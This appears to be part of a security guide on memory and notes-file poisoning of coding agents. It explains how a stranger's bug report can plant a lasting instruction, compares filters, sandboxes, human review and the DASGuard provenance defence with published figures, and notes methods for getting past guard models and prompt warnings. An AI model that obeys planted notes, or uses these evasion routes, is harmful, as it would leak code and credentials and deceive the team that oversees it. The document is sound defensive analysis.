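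Operators can't rely on the model to protect these files. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) describes how testers told agents to edit their own memory and AGENT.md files, which helped make later requests look like authorised debugging. Many of these agents took instructions from anyone on the company's internal network, so the testers had an easier start than a stranger who can only file a bug report.

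Write-protecting AGENTS.md would not keep out the stranger's line, because the notes file has to stay writable. If the harness loads the notes every morning alongside AGENTS.md, the line is as effective as before. Protection also delays legitimate updates. When the build command changes, the agent can only propose a correction to AGENTS.md and wait for someone to make it.

### Settings, hooks and saved programs

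Blocking changes to hooks prevents attacks that even a very cautious model could not stop. NVIDIA also advises operators never to mount writable storage in a location that programs are later run from. Under that rule, the team's persistent folder could hold notes and test data, but not shell startup files.

A coding agent can follow that advice only in part, because the team keeps the agent's code in order to run it. A hostile line in a test script will run the next time someone runs the tests.

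In SafeClawArena, an independent test of such limits, Niu and colleagues found that SeClaw has fewer settings to tamper with than OpenClaw, so 6 of 10 attacks on the configuration were impossible. SeClaw also audits the agent's memory and can roll it back to a snapshot. But the attacks these features should stop succeeded only about one percentage point less often than on OpenClaw, averaged over five models.

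Across all 60 tasks that attack persistent state, the average attack success rate was 55.7% on OpenClaw and 45.3% on SeClaw. If six of the 60 attacks were impossible on SeClaw, that would be enough to explain nearly all of the difference. The change varied widely by model, with GPT-5.4's rate falling from 76.7% to 30.0% and Claude Opus 4.6's rising from 10.0% to 31.7%. The two platforms differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one defence.

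Fixed settings would do nothing about the notes file, since the stranger's line needs neither a hook nor a changed setting.

### Keeping notes apart from instructions

The team could stop loading the notes automatically and let the agent search them when it needs something. Going by XSPI-Bench, that would roughly halve the chance that the stranger's line comes back, but also the chance that the agent sees a useful note, unless the agent is better at finding those.

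A harness can also give notes less authority. Claude Code used to put the user's saved memories in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model usually weighs more heavily than other text. Anthropic took them out in response to Cisco's poisoned-memory demonstration. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by one of the people behind that demonstration, calls this the right fix for the route they had found. (OWASP is a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks.)

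Labelling text as data inside the prompt seems to give little protection on its own. Tan and colleagues tested StruQ, which uses a fixed template to separate instructions from data, against their ClawTrojan attacks. The share of malicious steps that succeeded fell from 95.5% to 93.8%.

Even perfect separation of instructions from information would not stop an agent from acting on a false fact, such as a wrong address for the release server.

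### Filters that look for malicious text

A filter could check the stranger's text when the agent first reads it, and again when a later session loads the saved text. Xie and colleagues tested four open-source filters at both points. For the second test, they counted only attacks in which the agent had saved the text and a later session had loaded it.

| Filter | Caught when planted | Caught when taking effect |
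|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 14.8% | 36.2% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% |

PIGuard did best, but using it at both points would still miss about 54% of attacks (0.852 × 0.638) if its catches at the two points were unrelated. Detection rates are probably this low because a stored instruction can look like ordinary work. For example, the team itself might write "Send a copy of each release to the backup server."

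These are small, freely available models, and Llama Guard is mainly meant to detect harmful content, not prompt injection, so the results don't show how well commercial products work. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes two protections in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. Classifiers remove suspected injections before the assistant saves a memory, and another check compares each explicit request to save a memory with what the user wanted. The second check seems more promising for the stranger's line, because nobody asked the agent to record a new release server. Microsoft gives no detection rates for either.

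Other tests of filters have also been discouraging. In SafeClawArena, a guard model that screened incoming text lowered the success rate of the attacks it was meant to stop by about six points. NVIDIA's testers report that they routinely got past both warnings in the prompt and second models that judge an agent's actions. One method was to ask for a package installation, which looks normal but also runs the attacker's code. NVIDIA recommends sandboxes instead and makes one of them, so it has some commercial interest in that conclusion, but the finding agrees with Niu and colleagues' results.

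### Version history and human review

If the notes file has a version history, a developer can see every line that the agent added on Monday. The team could also hold new lines back until someone approves them, so that Tuesday's session loads only reviewed notes. The history has to be stored where the agent can't rewrite it, preferably outside the container.

A reviewer who sees only the new line may still approve it. In NVIDIA's Codex test, a reviewer who relied on the pull request summary would have missed the planted delay. Showing where each line came from would help, because a developer would probably question a new release server if it were labeled as coming from a stranger's bug report.

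People also get used to approving things. In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) added a layer to OpenClaw that checks each tool call and pauses risky ones until a person responds. They ran 47 attacks on six models. The layer raised the share of attacks stopped from 83.0% to 91.5% with Claude Opus 4.6, and from 17.0% to 19.1% with DeepSeek V3.2. Most of the protection therefore came from the choice of model. Shan and colleagues left tests with human operators for later work, so the figures don't show how often a busy developer would approve a risky call.

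Their layer checks each call separately, so it can miss an attack made up of several harmless-looking steps. Adding a sentence to a notes file would probably look harmless too.

NVIDIA warns against remembering approvals. If a developer once lets the agent edit a shell startup file for a good reason, a saved approval could let the agent change the same file later on an attacker's instructions. But asking every time means more prompts, which make careless approval more likely. NVIDIA also recommends blocking the most dangerous changes outright, which leaves people with fewer decisions to make.

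Logs and checksums help mainly with investigation. Microsoft records each change to Copilot's memory in the customer's audit log, where security staff can search for it. The open-source tool in *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) stores a SHA-256 hash of the agent's memory to detect changes the agent didn't make. The hash check could reveal that a library had edited the notes file directly, but it would not flag the stranger's line, because the agent wrote that line itself in the normal way.

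### Tracing where text came from

The most direct response to the stranger's line is to record that it came from a stranger. Tan and colleagues built a defence called DASGuard (for "detect, attribute, sanitize") around this idea. It runs in the harness and checks each operation before it takes effect. On Monday, it would handle the line roughly as follows.

1. The agent asks to add the line to its notes. DASGuard applies the edit to a shadow copy of the file, leaving the real one unchanged, and examines only the new text.

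2. It looks for passages that act as instructions. Each passage s gets a score

   D(s) = max{R(s), E(s), M(s)}

   where R is a match with a written rule, E is similarity in meaning to known examples, and M is a match with something DASGuard flagged before. Because the score is the maximum, one strong signal is enough. DASGuard also joins nearby fragments that make up an instruction only when combined.

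3. It traces the source. Text from the user or the system counts as trusted. Text already in the workspace counts as clean, unless it overlaps with an earlier finding. Everything else, including the bug report, is untrusted. DASGuard also considers where the text is going, what it would do there, and whether the user clearly authorised it.

4. It decides what to do. If the passage would change the agent's instructions or cause an outside action without authorisation, DASGuard blocks the whole operation. It keeps passages that the user authorised. It cleans other passages if the risk is high and the source isn't trusted, by deleting them, quoting them as data or marking them as unverified.

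5. If it has blocked nothing, it writes the approved or cleaned version to the real file. It remembers what it flagged, so that it can recognise the same text when the agent copies it elsewhere.

DASGuard would probably reject the stranger's line at the fourth step, because the user asked for a bug fix and said nothing about releases.

Tan and colleagues compared it with several existing defences, some of which they had to adapt for their simulated workspace. ClawKeeper adds rules and monitoring to OpenClaw, PromptShield is a filter, and CaMeL restricts where untrusted data can go. All results in the table are from tests with GPT-5.4.

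| Defence | Malicious steps that succeeded | Attack samples in which every malicious step succeeded | False alarms on clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 89.1% | 1.1% |
| ClawKeeper | 94.3% | 86.1% | 2.2% |
| PromptShield-8B | 88.7% | 77.9% | 3.3% |
| CaMeL | 74.3% | 52.5% | 5.4% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% | 5.9% | 13.0% |
| DASGuard without source labels | 92.7% | 82.6% | – |

DASGuard prevented about five in six of the attacks that succeeded without a defence. Removing the source labels took away nearly all of that benefit (last row), so recognising instructions is almost useless here without information about who wrote them.

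The false alarm rate is much less certain than the success rate. The 13.0% figure represents 12 of the 92 steps in 23 clean samples. Tan and colleagues classify half of these alarms, 6.5% of all clean steps, as overblocking. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21% even if the steps were independent, and steps from the same sample aren't. Some samples were borderline cases chosen because they look relevant to security, so ordinary work might cause fewer alarms. At 13%, a team that gave its agent ten requests a day would see more than one false alarm daily.

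In the published timings, an attack step took 31.0 seconds on average with DASGuard and 43.0 seconds without any defence, probably because blocked attacks end early. Since these times are for attack steps, they don't show how much DASGuard slows ordinary work.

Tan and colleagues counted a step as partial, not as a success, if DASGuard stopped the main harm but some unsafe text remained. The 15.8% success rate therefore doesn't mean that the other 84.2% left a clean workspace. If the workspace persists, the remaining text could still matter the next day.

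DASGuard was weakest against attacks that falsify documents, which succeeded on 29.0% of steps, compared with 12.2% for attacks that disclose private information. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that false facts are the easiest thing to plant. A wrong server address doesn't look like an instruction, so a detector that looks for instructions may miss it.

The rule for labelling text as clean leaves another gap. If DASGuard misses the line on Monday, it treats the line as ordinary workspace text on Tuesday and gives it a cleaner label than it had when it arrived. The malicious library from NVIDIA's test might avoid the check altogether, because DASGuard examines only operations that the agent proposes. It would presumably check the build command but not the file that the library writes during the build.

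Tan and colleagues wrote both DASGuard and the attacks used to test it, and nobody outside the group appears to have published a test. The group hasn't yet tried attacks designed to evade it. They suggest that an attacker could use specialised language, spread an instruction over many files or imitate the project's own conventions. Imitating the conventions sounds easy for the example team, since theirs are in a public repository.

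### What the published lists recommend

NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory and recommends six more. It uses "workspace" to mean the project folder, which is only part of what the agent can change. The table applies each control to the line in the notes file.

| Control | Status | Effect on the stranger's line |
|---|---|---|
| Allow network access only to known-good addresses | Mandatory | May stop the upload, but leaves the line |
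| Block writes outside the project folder | Mandatory | None if the notes are in that folder |
| Block writes to configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Stops the line only if the notes count as configuration |
| Block reads outside the project folder | Recommended | Limits what the line can make the agent collect |
| Run hooks, skills and other helper programs in the sandbox too | Recommended | None, though it contains a planted hook |
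| Use a virtual machine that doesn't share the host's kernel (the core of its operating system) | Recommended | None, though it protects the host |
| Ask for approval every time an action breaks the isolation rules | Recommended | Gives someone a chance to notice the upload |
| Supply secrets only as needed, preferably through a broker | Recommended | Leaves fewer keys for the line to misuse |
| Rebuild or delete the sandbox regularly | Recommended | Removes the line, along with the notes |

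The three mandatory controls stop the more dangerous forms of persistence, such as startup files and hooks, but none of them reliably removes a bad line from a file the agent is supposed to write. For the most part, they limit what that line can do.

OWASP's Top 10 for agentic applications lists risks rather than controls. The entry that best fits the notes file is ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* summarises it as planting false knowledge, biased logic or hidden behaviour that takes effect across sessions or agents. The bug report belongs under ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do.

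Several other entries apply to the team's container. In announcing the list, OWASP (2025) includes leaked credentials under ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, and describes ASI04 as covering supply chain vulnerabilities, which would include the malicious library. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution, which fits a planted startup file, and ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, which fits a misleading pull request summary.

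PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* recommends checking what the agent writes, separating memory by user, scoring entries by their source, letting unverified entries expire, and having people review risky ones. PointGuard sells a product that does some of this. Expiry is the only one of these measures that would work without anyone recognising the line as suspicious, but the line could take effect before it expired. In the example, any expiry time longer than two days would leave the line in place for Wednesday's release.

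### When a lesson looks like an attack

The agent keeps notes to change what it does in later sessions, and an attacker wants the notes to do that too. According to Xie and colleagues, distinguishing legitimate changes from manipulation is a challenge that agents without lasting state don't face. They add that one session can serve both the user and the attacker, so completing the user's task doesn't show that the notes are safe.

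Consider three lines that the agent might write on Monday.

- "The login test fails at random, so run it twice." The agent learned this from its own tests.
- "The new parser needs the strict setting." This came from a package's documentation.
- "Every release also goes to the backup server." This came from the bug report.

All three are instructions for a later session, and none contains an obviously malicious word. A filter that checks only the wording has little basis for rejecting the third. A rule based on the source would reject it, but would also reject the correct and useful advice about the parser. Under Tan and colleagues' principle, outside text can inform the agent but can't become a future instruction unless the user clearly allows it, so the user would have to approve the line about the parser.

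Microsoft's first design principle is even stricter because it allows a memory only when it reflects what the user legitimately intended. Applied literally, it would exclude many of the notes that make an agent better at its job, such as the one about the random test failure, which nobody asked the agent to record.

Sources also become harder to trace as the agent works. Suppose it reads a bug report, a manual and some test results, then writes one sentence based on all three. If the sentence takes the label of its least trusted source, most of a coding agent's notes will soon be untrusted, because the agent constantly reads outside text. If the sentence counts as the agent's own, an attacker only has to get the agent to rephrase an instruction for that instruction to be trusted.

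The team can avoid part of this problem by considering what would happen if a note were wrong. A false claim that a test is unreliable normally wastes a few minutes, while a false release address can expose the code. The team can therefore keep release addresses, permissions and exceptions to review in files that only people edit, and have the release program ignore any notes about them. The agent can still learn the many small things that do little harm if it gets them wrong.

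Some harmful notes would still look low-risk. The stranger might submit a change that breaks the login check, along with a bug report claiming that the login test fails at random and is safe to ignore. If the agent saved that claim, the note would name no server, grant no permission, and closely resemble one the agent might write after ordinary work. The team would need a GitHub rule that blocks changes from reaching the main branch while the test is failing, regardless of what the agent has recorded about it.
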